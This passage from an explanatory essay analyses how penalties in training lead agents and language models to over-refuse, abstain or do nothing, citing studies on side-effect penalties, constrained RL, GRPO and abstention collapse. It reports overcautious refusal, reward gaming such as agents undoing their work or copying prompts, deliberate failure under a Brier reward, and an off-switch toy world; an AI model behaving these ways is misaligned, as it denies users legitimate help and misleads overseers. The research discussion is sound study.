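The estimate can therefore be speculative, and small changes in it can reverse the decision. Suppose a strike would kill an average of 0.5 bystanders, while its target, if spared, has a 5% chance of killing 20 people. Holding back would lead to an average of one death, so the strike looks justified. If the chance is only 1%, holding back would lead to an average of 0.2 deaths. Intelligence officers would struggle to tell 5% from 1%, and those who favour a strike have a reason to choose the higher figure. After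 the strike, investigators can look for dead bystanders, but they cannot count the people the target would have killed. Similarly, Colombian units could exaggerate their success because few people checked whom they had killed.

Dunlap is still right that leaving out the second number means setting it at zero, which is plainly wrong when an attack is about to happen. A government could ask for a range of estimates from analysts who had not proposed the strike. Comparing their earlier estimates with what spared targets went on to do would at least show whether the analysts habitually exaggerate. The estimates would also have to include the attacks that might follow if the strike killed civilians.

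### Civilian cooperation and the commander's mission

An army benefits militarily from restraint mainly when it needs help from civilians. Felter says that a civilian death during the 2003 advance on Baghdad, however tragic, would not have stopped American forces from overthrowing Saddam Hussein. Once they were fighting insurgents who hid among the population, a similar death could deprive them of information about who the insurgents were. Even then, Felter and Shapiro warn, restraint wins limited support for a government that people consider corrupt or illegitimate.

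The political scientist Scott Sagan, who edited the collection, argues that military advantage is not the only reason for restraint. He thinks soldiers should take some risks to protect civilians even when this does not help them win, and that their society should accept some risk of a longer war or even defeat. On his view, evidence about tips and attacks helps to show the military disadvantages of restraint, but it does not settle whether soldiers have a duty to exercise restraint.

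When restraint helps the mission, a commander has a stake in that benefit only if he is judged on the mission. McChrystal answered for the whole war, so he had reason to care about lost tips and later attacks as well as civilian deaths. The Ranger commander worried about what a single bad raid would do to his unit. Officers judged only on the civilians they harmed could do best by staying on their bases, much as some peacekeepers did. If the army counted only enemies killed, lost tips would hurt an officer's record only when they led to fewer reported kills.

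McChrystal said that the troops who best understood the need for restraint had spent a long time in one area and dealt regularly with its people. These troops were also more likely to still be there when residents came forward with information.

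## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn to do nothing

In reinforcement learning, only the score shapes the agent's behaviour, so if standing still scores best, training produces an agent that stands still. An officer whose army judges him only on the civilians he harms could also stay on his base, but he would still have orders to follow and colleagues to face.

### Returns for moving and for standing still

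Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers and loses 5 for each collision. Its return is its total score for one run. Before training, it delivers a parcel in one run out of twenty and averages 1.2 collisions per run. With enough practice, it would deliver a parcel in nine runs out of ten and collide in only one run out of ten.

| | Average return with reward and penalty | Average return with the penalty alone |
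|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |
| Moving, before practice | 0.5 − 6 = −5.5 | −6 |
| Moving, after practice | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 | −0.5 |

If the designer leaves out the reward for deliveries, a robot that moves can never score above zero, so standing still is the best policy however skilled the robot is. This is the inaction trap. *G* and *M* are both 0, so the threshold for acting is 1.

With both scores in place, the best policy is to move, but training may never find it. An untrained robot loses 5.5 points per run by moving and nothing by standing still, so training at first makes it move less. It then gets little practice at avoiding collisions and may settle on standing still, a local optimum, even though a much better policy exists. Engineers usually make the agent try some actions at random, but this helps only if the random actions continue long enough for the agent to become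 competent.

A large enough penalty can teach even a skilled robot to stand still. If the penalty for each collision were 100 points, the robot would average 9 − 10 = −1 by moving. If a collision really did that much harm, the robot should stand still, and the designer should look for a safer one.

### Penalties on side effects

Designers cannot list every object that a robot should not break, so in the late 2010s researchers tried to write a single penalty for unwanted changes to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed giving the agent a total reward at each step of

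*r* − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has departed from a baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward.

If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. Under two of the three measures of *d* they tested, agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, although this did not get them to their own goal any sooner.

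Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, the agent isn't penalized for the customer's meal, because he would have eaten it anyway. The baseline fails when the agent's task is to prevent something. In a second toy world, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that was carrying it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every later step in which the vase is intact. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

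The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It penalises each action only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. Combined with a simulation of each action's delayed effects, this baseline avoided both problems in the toy worlds. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a remaining flaw with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. It would also receive no penalty for letting go of the wheel, because the outcome would match the baseline exactly. This kind of penalty doesn't apply to harmful omissions, so only the task reward can make the agent prevent harm.

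The choice of *d* matters too. If *d* measures only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, it reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore measured how many possible states an action makes unreachable, compared with the baseline.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, combined the stepwise baseline with another measure. They gave the agent a set of randomly chosen extra goals and penalised it for changing its ability to pursue them. If *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the agent could pursue extra goal *i* after action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent receives

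*r* − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(∅)

The penalty for doing nothing is zero. In most of the toy worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue the extra goals. Every *Q*ᵢ(*a*) was then 0, the fraction was 1, and the net reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ. At the usual λ of 0.67, this was 0.33, so finishing the task was worthwhile. At a λ of 1.5, it would be −0.5, and the agent would do better to wait until time ran out. Agents with λ above 1 never reached the goal, which is consistent with the formula.

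In one of the toy worlds, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. Turner and colleagues counted it a success if the agent did nothing and let itself be shut down with the task unfinished.

They suggest a designer could lower λ gradually until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on their penalty but adjusts its weight while the agent operates, with a mathematical guarantee on how often violations occur. This guarantee limits overreach but not underperformance, since an agent that did nothing would normally satisfy it.

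### Training under a cost limit

Constrained training replaces the weight with a limit. The agent receives a reward for the task and, separately, a cost for each failure. The algorithm looks for the policy π that will

maximise *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *L*

where *J* is the expected total reward, *C* the expected total cost and *L* the limit. If a failure costs 1 and can happen only once per attempt, a limit of 0.01 allows roughly one failure in a hundred attempts. The designer no longer has to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. But a policy of doing nothing usually meets any limit, and an unskilled agent may have no other policy that does.

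In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), Mani, Mai and colleagues tested constrained policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm of this kind, on a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a given angle without dropping it. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often during training but also became more cautious. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and settled on not moving.

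Mani and colleagues attribute the inaction to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's early experience. They argue that heavy penalties early in training discourage the agent from exploring, so it never gathers the experience that would correct its estimate of the risk. This is plausible, but the limit on failures alone could produce the same result. A hand that has not yet learned to handle a pen will probably drop it far more than once in a hundred attempts if it moves, so it may have to keep still to stay within the limit. Varying the limit cannot show which explanation is right. Mani and colleagues also tried resetting an agent during training, a published remedy for primacy bias, but the resets caused many more failures and improved performance little.

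In a small grid world, an agent had to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. Stepping into the water ended the run with a penalty, and only reaching the goal earned a reward. An ordinary agent learned to expect low returns everywhere, even far from the water. It could not stay in place, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When the researchers also told the agent how far each square was from the water, it learned to reach the goal.

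Real tasks rarely come with such a measurement, so Mani and colleagues trained a second program to estimate, from the agent's own recent experience, how many steps it was from a failure. The agent received this estimate along with its usual observations. With constrained policy optimisation on the pen task, the average score rose from 4,154 to 7,176, and the number of drops during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose from 9% to 47%, while the total penalties for collisions fell by about a quarter. Results varied widely between the five runs of each experiment, but better information usually reduced both kinds of failure, whereas changing the penalty normally reduces one at the expense of the other.

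### Stacked penalties in a text model

A language model has to write something, so its nearest equivalent to doing nothing is writing text that draws few penalties. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. Posts that resembled real users' successful posts typically earned rewards of 0.1 to 0.8.

In Krishnan and Evans's first long run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight of its attempts at an article were identical, with just the headline and a link. Krishnan and Evans think the model had learned that identical answers were safe. Group-relative training neither rewards nor penalizes identical answers.

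They responded by penalising similar answers, repeated phrases and other patterns, in addition to the existing penalty for copying the prompt. The model then began to reproduce its prompt, including the standing instructions it had seen throughout training. Copying may still have lost the model fewer points on average, because an original post could incur several penalties at once.

Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75%. They recommend that the largest possible total penalty not exceed half of a typical reward, a rule of thumb based on one small model. They also reworded the prompt, so the lower penalties may not account for all of the improvement. Their figures conflict. In one passage the original penalties added up to 0.85, while in another the original total was 2.8 and 0.85 is the total after the cut. A total of 0.85 would break their own rule, since it exceeds even their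 largest typical reward.

Other recent work also uses small penalties. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents on games and other tasks, gives 10 points for success and deducts 10 for failure, but only 0.5 for an invalid action. An attempt with no clear result scores 0, so an agent with less than an even chance of winning could still gain by stalling if the game allowed it. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared penalties of different sizes and found that a penalty of one-tenth of the success reward destabilised training, one-hundredth made no difference, and one-fortieth gave a clear improvement. The useful range was narrow and may differ for other tasks.

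### Separate scores for the path and the outcome

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) argues that agents need penalties, and that penalties cause inaction when they are badly designed. Bojie Li works for Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and deals with customer service for its users, so the company has a commercial interest in training such agents. An agent of this kind may resolve a billing dispute by phoning someone who has asked not to be called. An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the agent accomplished the task, cannot discourage this, and may encourage it if breaking the rule makes success more likely.

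Li and Shi score each run in two channels. The first is the outcome reward. In the second, a program checks every action against fixed rules. If the agent breaks a rule, for example by deleting files it should not touch, the text that produced that action receives its own penalty, unlike in standard GRPO. A required step, such as reading a file before overwriting it, earns a credit. The method scales the two channels separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

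The penalty matters most when every attempt fails, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If an attempt's total reward is *R* = *O* + βΦ, where *O* is the outcome, Φ the score for the path and β its weight, the spread of rewards within the group is

Var(*R*) = Var(*O*) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(*O*, Φ)

When all the attempts fail, *O* is the same for each, so the first and last terms are zero and all the learning comes from Φ.

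Suppose four attempts to repair a program all fail. Two delete a test file and lose a point each, one makes careful edits, and one does nothing. The rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, from which GRPO calculates advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. Training therefore encourages idleness as strongly as careful work. A smaller penalty would not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks with the penalty. If the careful attempt had repaired the program and earned a point, its advantage would have been about 1.5 and the idle attempt's only 0.3.

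Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical theorems under five scoring schemes, with three runs of each. One scheme only penalised steps that the proof checker rejected. Success fell to practically zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid every penalty by attempting nothing. The model kept working in every run of the three schemes without a penalty, even the one that gave credit for any valid step, useful or not. When Li and Shi combined the penalty with credit for progress, two runs collapsed and the third reached full success. No scheme combined the penalty with an outcome reward alone, so the comparison cannot show how well an outcome reward prevents this collapse.

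The best evidence on the combined method comes from TerminalBench, a set of tasks an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each method.

| Average per attempt | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and path channel |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12% | 10% |

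Violations fell by more than 80%, and the model became more active, so it had not learned to do nothing. But it completed very few tasks with either method, and the difference between 12% and 10% is well within the variation between runs. The experiment cannot show whether the penalties would hold back a model that was good at these tasks. On simpler tasks that Li and Shi designed themselves, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters kept a high success rate while violations fell almost to zero.

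Agents can also become more active without doing better work. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model received credits for running tests and making edits as it tried to repair software. Its productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, but it still fixed practically no bugs. Li and Shi acknowledge that the credits directly rewarded some of this activity. The credits less easily explain why the penalised behaviour also declined.

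All of these models are small, and none of the agents dealt with real customers. Li and Shi say that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, so replication by another group would be especially valuable.

### "Penalize commission, never omission"

The first of Li and Shi's four rules for designing penalties is to penalise specific actions that a program can verify, never a lack of progress. They shorten this to "penalize commission, never omission". If an agent loses a point for every unproductive step, it minimises its penalty by taking no steps.

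As general advice about agents, penalising violations but not inaction would repeat the mistake made with India's loan officers, who risked an inquiry if they made a bad loan but nothing if they failed to make a good one. It works in Li and Shi's method because the outcome reward already scores failure below success. Suppose that success earns 1 point and a violation loses 0.5. An agent that succeeds within the rules scores 1, one that succeeds by breaking a rule scores 0.5, and one that does nothing scores 0. The idle agent already misses the point it could have earned, so it needs no further penalty. Without the outcome reward, the same three agents score 0, −0.5 and 0, so doing nothing ties for the best score.

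Their first rule therefore depends on their second, which is to keep the outcome reward as the main reason for acting. Even then, whether penalties discourage the agent from acting depends on its chance of success. Li and Shi found this on a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. They added generic rules, such as confirming before making a call, that had little to do with what the benchmark rewarded. Within a few rounds of training, the agent had stopped making the risky calls and fallen into the inaction trap. An agent trained on the outcome alone began with an average reward of only about 0.09. At that level of skill, penalties averaging more than this per attempt would make trying worse than doing nothing.

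Rules drawn from the task itself, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause a collapse. But agents trained with these rules never did better on average than agents trained on the outcome alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which of the permitted changes the customer wanted, and no simple rule can check that.

The third rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative. For example, an agent is penalised for overwriting a file it hasn't read and credited for reading the file first. This penalises the omission of a required step, but only once the agent acts, so it has no effect on an agent that never touches the file. In Li and Shi's tests, training without the credits was slower and less stable.

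The fourth rule is that the agent must be able to discover the correct behaviour and must not be able to cheat the check. Li and Shi tested the first part with a protected file that an agent could change only after reading an access list and requesting permission. If the agent skipped either step, the computer reported success but left the file unchanged. The untrained model never read the list, even with the rule in its instructions, so it was never rewarded for doing so. Every method based on rewards alone failed completely, while a single demonstration led to perfect results on new examples. Likewise, an agent can learn from a penalty to avoid the wrong action and still not learn the correct one.

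On the second part, Li and Shi replaced their fixed rules with a language model that judged whether each action broke them. The model flagged every violation, but also about 6% of proper actions. Agents trained on its penalties committed more than twice as many violations as those trained on the fixed rules, and completed no tasks. Li and Shi attribute this to the false alarms, which resemble the unfounded complaints that deter careful officers in Prendergast's model of policing. Results under the fixed rules were uneven. The success rate averaged 0.33 across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce.

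## Language models trained with penalties for wrong answers

Many tests for language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model usually gains nothing by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess at hard exam questions. It argues that this grading rewards guessing, which helps explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements.

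Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Both can answer 600 correctly, and a guess on any of the other 400 has a one-in-five chance of being right. If one model guesses on those 400, it scores 680 points on average and gives 320 false answers. If the other answers "I don't know" to them, it gives no false answers but ranks lower, with 600 points. The test doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, so *H* in the threshold formula is 0 and any chance of being right justifies an answer.

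*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucination to pretraining as well as grading, because learning to predict the next word already creates statistical pressure towards such errors.

### Plus one, zero and minus lambda

The obvious remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, which is the scoring behind Chow's threshold of λ / (1 + λ). A wrong answer then counts as overreach, and a needless "I don't know" as underperformance. With λ = 1, the guessing model in the example scores 680 − 320 = 360, and the one that abstains still scores 600.

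Several groups have trained models on this scoring. TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses λ = 1. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruthRL reduced hallucination without runaway refusal.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested a range of penalties using a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of λ = 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only about 10% of the easier ones.

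Some of those abstentions were unnecessary. When the researchers asked the λ = 1 model again each time it abstained, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

With a larger penalty of λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only about 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. It could have scored higher by answering, since the λ = 10 model averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20, while a model that always abstains gets 0. The training also deducted half of λ for badly formatted or overlong replies, so at λ = 20 an attempt that ran too long lost 10 points, which may have contributed to the model abstaining on everything.

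They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The table gives results per 100 problems. The last two columns show the scores for those results under the scoring rule.

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 81 | 25 |
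| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors but lost one right answer in a hundred. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but lost about 25 right answers, or seven for each error avoided. This trade raises the score if λ = 10 and lowers it if λ = 1.

### Penalties stated in the prompt

Telling an existing model the penalty for a wrong answer would be much cheaper than training a new one. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. They told each model that it could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose it 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, almost regardless of the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points,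 so it would score far higher by always abstaining. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no more responsive to the penalty than the others.

Other tests suggest that frontier models respond to stated stakes, but badly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains. Moon also cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained too often, declining to answer 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

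Moon's own experiment shows that abstention can rise for reasons other than the scoring rule. It tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and followed Kalai and colleagues' wording, in which a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0. Answering therefore gives a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention to 91%. With that line, however, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points.

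Abstention was already at 93% when *t* was 0.5, so it had little room to rise. But raising *t* also had little effect where abstention was lower. Without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as *t* went from 0.5 to 0.9. In four other open models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. The 12 versions did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did it on 40%.

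The models might have ignored the threshold because they did not know how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them its probability of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own chances, raising the threshold changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

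### Why training can overshoot the threshold

Training on the penalty works better than stating it, but the λ = 20 run shows that this training can overcorrect. Che and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation.

When engineers train a model with reinforcement learning, they usually penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same outputs. Most engineers would expect this KL penalty to stop a model that used to answer nearly everything from refusing nearly everything.

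Let *P* be the probability that the model answers a question and *v* its willingness to answer, where *P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*v*). If an answer has probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*m*(*q*) = *q* − λ(1 − *q*)

If each question had its own *v*, training would change it in proportion to

*P*(1 − *P*) × [*m*(*q*) − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

where *v*₀ is the original model's willingness and β the strength of the anchor. The first term in the square brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull back towards the original model.

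Both terms contain the factor *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand. A model that almost never answers has almost no chance to learn that answering would increase its reward. The anchor also weakens, because it weights each output by how often the trained model produces it, so answers that have almost disappeared barely affect it.

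A separate value of *v* for each question would still do little harm. On an easy question, *m*(*q*) is positive from the start, so willingness to answer would rise, and with a weak anchor the model would end up following Chow's rule. But in a real model, the same parameters affect the answers to many questions. If wrong answers to hard questions reduce a shared willingness to answer, the model also answers fewer easy ones.

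Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ = 4.5 points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's probability *q* of answering correctly is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.2 on the rest, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The average reward per question is −1.475 if the model answers everything, 0 if it answers nothing, and 0.225 if it answers only the easy questions. Early in training, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, so the model answers fewer questions of both kinds and its average reward rises towards 0.

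Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so after 1,000 steps it is about a tenth of what it was after 100. An engineer who watches only the average reward sees steady improvement while coverage collapses. In simulations with the same values of *q*, the best policy for a model with a strong internal signal of which questions it could answer was to answer about 47% of them, but the penalised model answered none.

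In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited internal signal, and the model can abstain during training. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would help prevent it, because the anchor's penalty would then grow without limit as answers disappeared, but standard training does not use that version.

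### Tests on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

To test whether real models behave this way, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mix of trivia questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. The model began each reply by choosing whether to answer or refuse. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000, it was no more than 0.00002.

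The model could still answer correctly. When the researchers forced it to reply, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that losses on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of training, the push from the reward was zero in the collapsed model and the anchor's pull was practically zero, as the theory predicts.

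A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended differently. Even before training, when the prompt let it abstain, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its answer rate collapsed by step 10 and stayed at about one in ten thousand for roughly 6,000 steps. The median probability of answering then returned to 1.0, though the mean reached only 0.65. Stopping training after a few thousand steps would have missed this recovery. Under the theory, such a recovery is possible but can take extremely long.

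The three conditions do not always produce a lasting collapse. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment on MATH, the model trained without a penalty was right 88.6% of the time. This is below the 90.9% needed to break even at λ = 10, so answering every problem would have lost points, yet the model trained at λ = 10 abstained on only a third of them. These models work through a problem before deciding whether to abstain, and Che and colleagues have not tested refusals that can come at any point in a reply. Mohamadi and colleagues also used scores on validation problems to choose which version of each model to report, so a later collapse would not appear in their results.

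### How group normalisation cancels the penalty

GRPO can also distort the penalty by cancelling the effect of its size when a model rarely answers. Suppose a model has become so reluctant to answer that a group of eight attempts at a question contains at most one answer. If that answer is wrong and λ is 4.5, the rewards are −4.5 and seven zeros, and the formula given earlier assigns the answer an advantage of −2.65. A right answer would get +2.65, from rewards of 1 and seven zeros. A penalty of 9 would also give −2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the penalty.

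Right and wrong answers therefore count equally, as if λ were 1, and the model's learned threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.5. An answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average under the chosen rule, but training still encourages it.

This happens only when the model answers less than about once per group. When answers are common, the chosen penalty still discourages those with a chance of being correct between 0.5 and 0.82. On such questions, the two effects balance when the model answers very roughly once per group, so the group size, rather than the penalty, determines how often it abstains.

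Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by calculating every possible outcome for a group and by training only four parameters attached to a frozen model, but they did not test it by training a whole model. The effect would not have changed TruthRL, since λ was already 1. Engineers can avoid it by leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Mohamadi and colleagues did, but this doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, a common way to save computation, doesn't prevent the collapse either.

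### Reporting confidence and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Only after training does the developer apply the threshold, by withholding answers whose confidence is too low. The reward in training is

α × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part after the first plus sign is the Brier score, which is highest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, reporting 0.3 earns an average of 0.79, while reporting 0.9 earns 0.43. The model makes a report every time, so the signal that corrects it does not fade as answering did.

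The first term is needed because the Brier score alone would reward deliberate failure. A model that gave an obviously wrong answer and reported a confidence of 0 would earn 1 point, more than the 0.79 for an honest attempt. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 and the deliberate failure still 1. Che and colleagues show that greater accuracy is always worthwhile when α is above 1.

In the three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in one run. The researchers estimated confidence from the models' internal activity with a simple trained formula. They did not have the models state their confidence in words, so such reports remain untested in this set-up.

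Other work supports this idea. Autor and colleagues' image classifiers also did better when engineers trained them neutrally and applied the ratio of harms afterwards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding language models for both correctness and a good Brier score improved their accuracy and the reliability of their stated confidence.

Other results are less favourable. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model of this kind and found that their own models, each trained for one penalty, scored higher whenever errors were penalised, especially when the penalty was high. Moon tried three times to train an open model, OLMo 3, to state its confidence. Two of the attempts produced a model that stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. The same method worked better on another model.

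Moon also applied a threshold to each model's estimate of the probability that its answer was true, after using graded examples to correct that estimate. At *t* = 0.5, this clearly beat letting the models decide for themselves whether to answer, if the graded examples came from the same questions. When Moon made the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less familiar subjects, the models scored worse at *t* = 0.75 than if they had always abstained. How well the threshold works depends on how accurate the estimates are, and a correction made on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

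### A race between learning and giving up

Accuracy can also improve during training, and this may rescue a model that would otherwise stop answering. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with the same scoring of 1, 0 and −λ. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Answering everything therefore breaks even at a critical penalty of

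λ\* = 0.701 / (1 − 0.701) = 2.34

Researchers trained a language model for 100 steps at four penalties for wrong answers and tested it on 500 new problems. Before training, the model had abstained on 2% of these problems.

| Penalty | Runs | Accuracy needed to break even | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of λ\* | 2 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 of λ\* | 1 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 times λ\* | 1 | 75% | 6% |
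| Four times λ\* | 2 | 90% | 99% or more |

At four times the critical penalty, the model abstained even on all the problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training. An agent following Chow's rule would have answered them.

At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model should have lost points by answering, yet it still answered 94% of the problems. Within 40 steps, while it was still answering, its accuracy on the training problems it answered rose past the 75% needed to break even, and from then on answering gained it points on average. Most of this rise was probably real learning rather than the effect of skipping the hardest problems, because accuracy rose by a similar amount in the runs at a quarter of the critical penalty, where the model skipped almost none. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering, well short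 of the 90% needed to break even.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. They tested the idea more thoroughly on a logic task, in which the model could take a guaranteed reward for an unproved claim or attempt a proof that earned a reward only if a checker accepted it. In a control they called the lottery, attempts were rewarded at random at the model's initial success rate, so getting better at proofs brought no extra reward. In nine pairs of runs where the claim initially earned more, five of the nine runs with the checker kept attempting proofs, while all nine lottery runs stopped. They ran no lottery for abstention, and only one run tested the penalty just above the critical value.

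The logic experiments also suggest a remedy. When the reward for valid proofs started high and was cut after the model had improved, the model kept attempting proofs at the lower reward. The same model failed to do so when it trained at the lower reward from the start. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small λ and raise it as accuracy improves, which Bottman and Oblomkov did not try.

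### Small models and frontier systems

The collapses occurred in models with at most 7 billion parameters, on short questions or puzzles, and Che and colleagues built their mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. These experiments therefore do not show that frontier models collapse in this way, or that a developer who penalised wrong answers would cause it. A model that is right 95% of the time gains by answering everything at any penalty below 19, so a more capable model could still gain under a much larger penalty on the same questions.

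At least 33 public frontier models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience, a harder test of knowledge that uses λ = 1. Che and colleagues infer that such models would at first drift towards abstaining if developers trained them on questions like these. It is unknown whether the drift would last, since a frontier model might learn faster or be better at telling which questions it can answer.

Studies of stated penalties have included frontier models, but the results conflict, and newer models may respond differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Moon tested models only up to 32 billion parameters. In three families of open models, the larger model made more use of the threshold when Moon supplied the probability, so frontier systems may respond more than the smallest models, which barely responded.

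A developer can test for a collapse, as Che and colleagues did, by making the model answer a sample of the questions it declined. If most of those answers are right, the model is abstaining too much, even if its average reward is still rising.

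## Refusal and overreach in deployed language models

Chatbot developers have to worry about harmful answers as well as wrong ones. A shopkeeper might ask which shoplifting methods to look out for, and a shoplifter might ask almost the same question. Helping the shoplifter is overreach, and refusing the shopkeeper is over-refusal. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that OpenAI has used the shopkeeper's question as an example of what a model should answer. Models with tools can delete files or send money, so their mistakes can be harder to undo than a bad reply.

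### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

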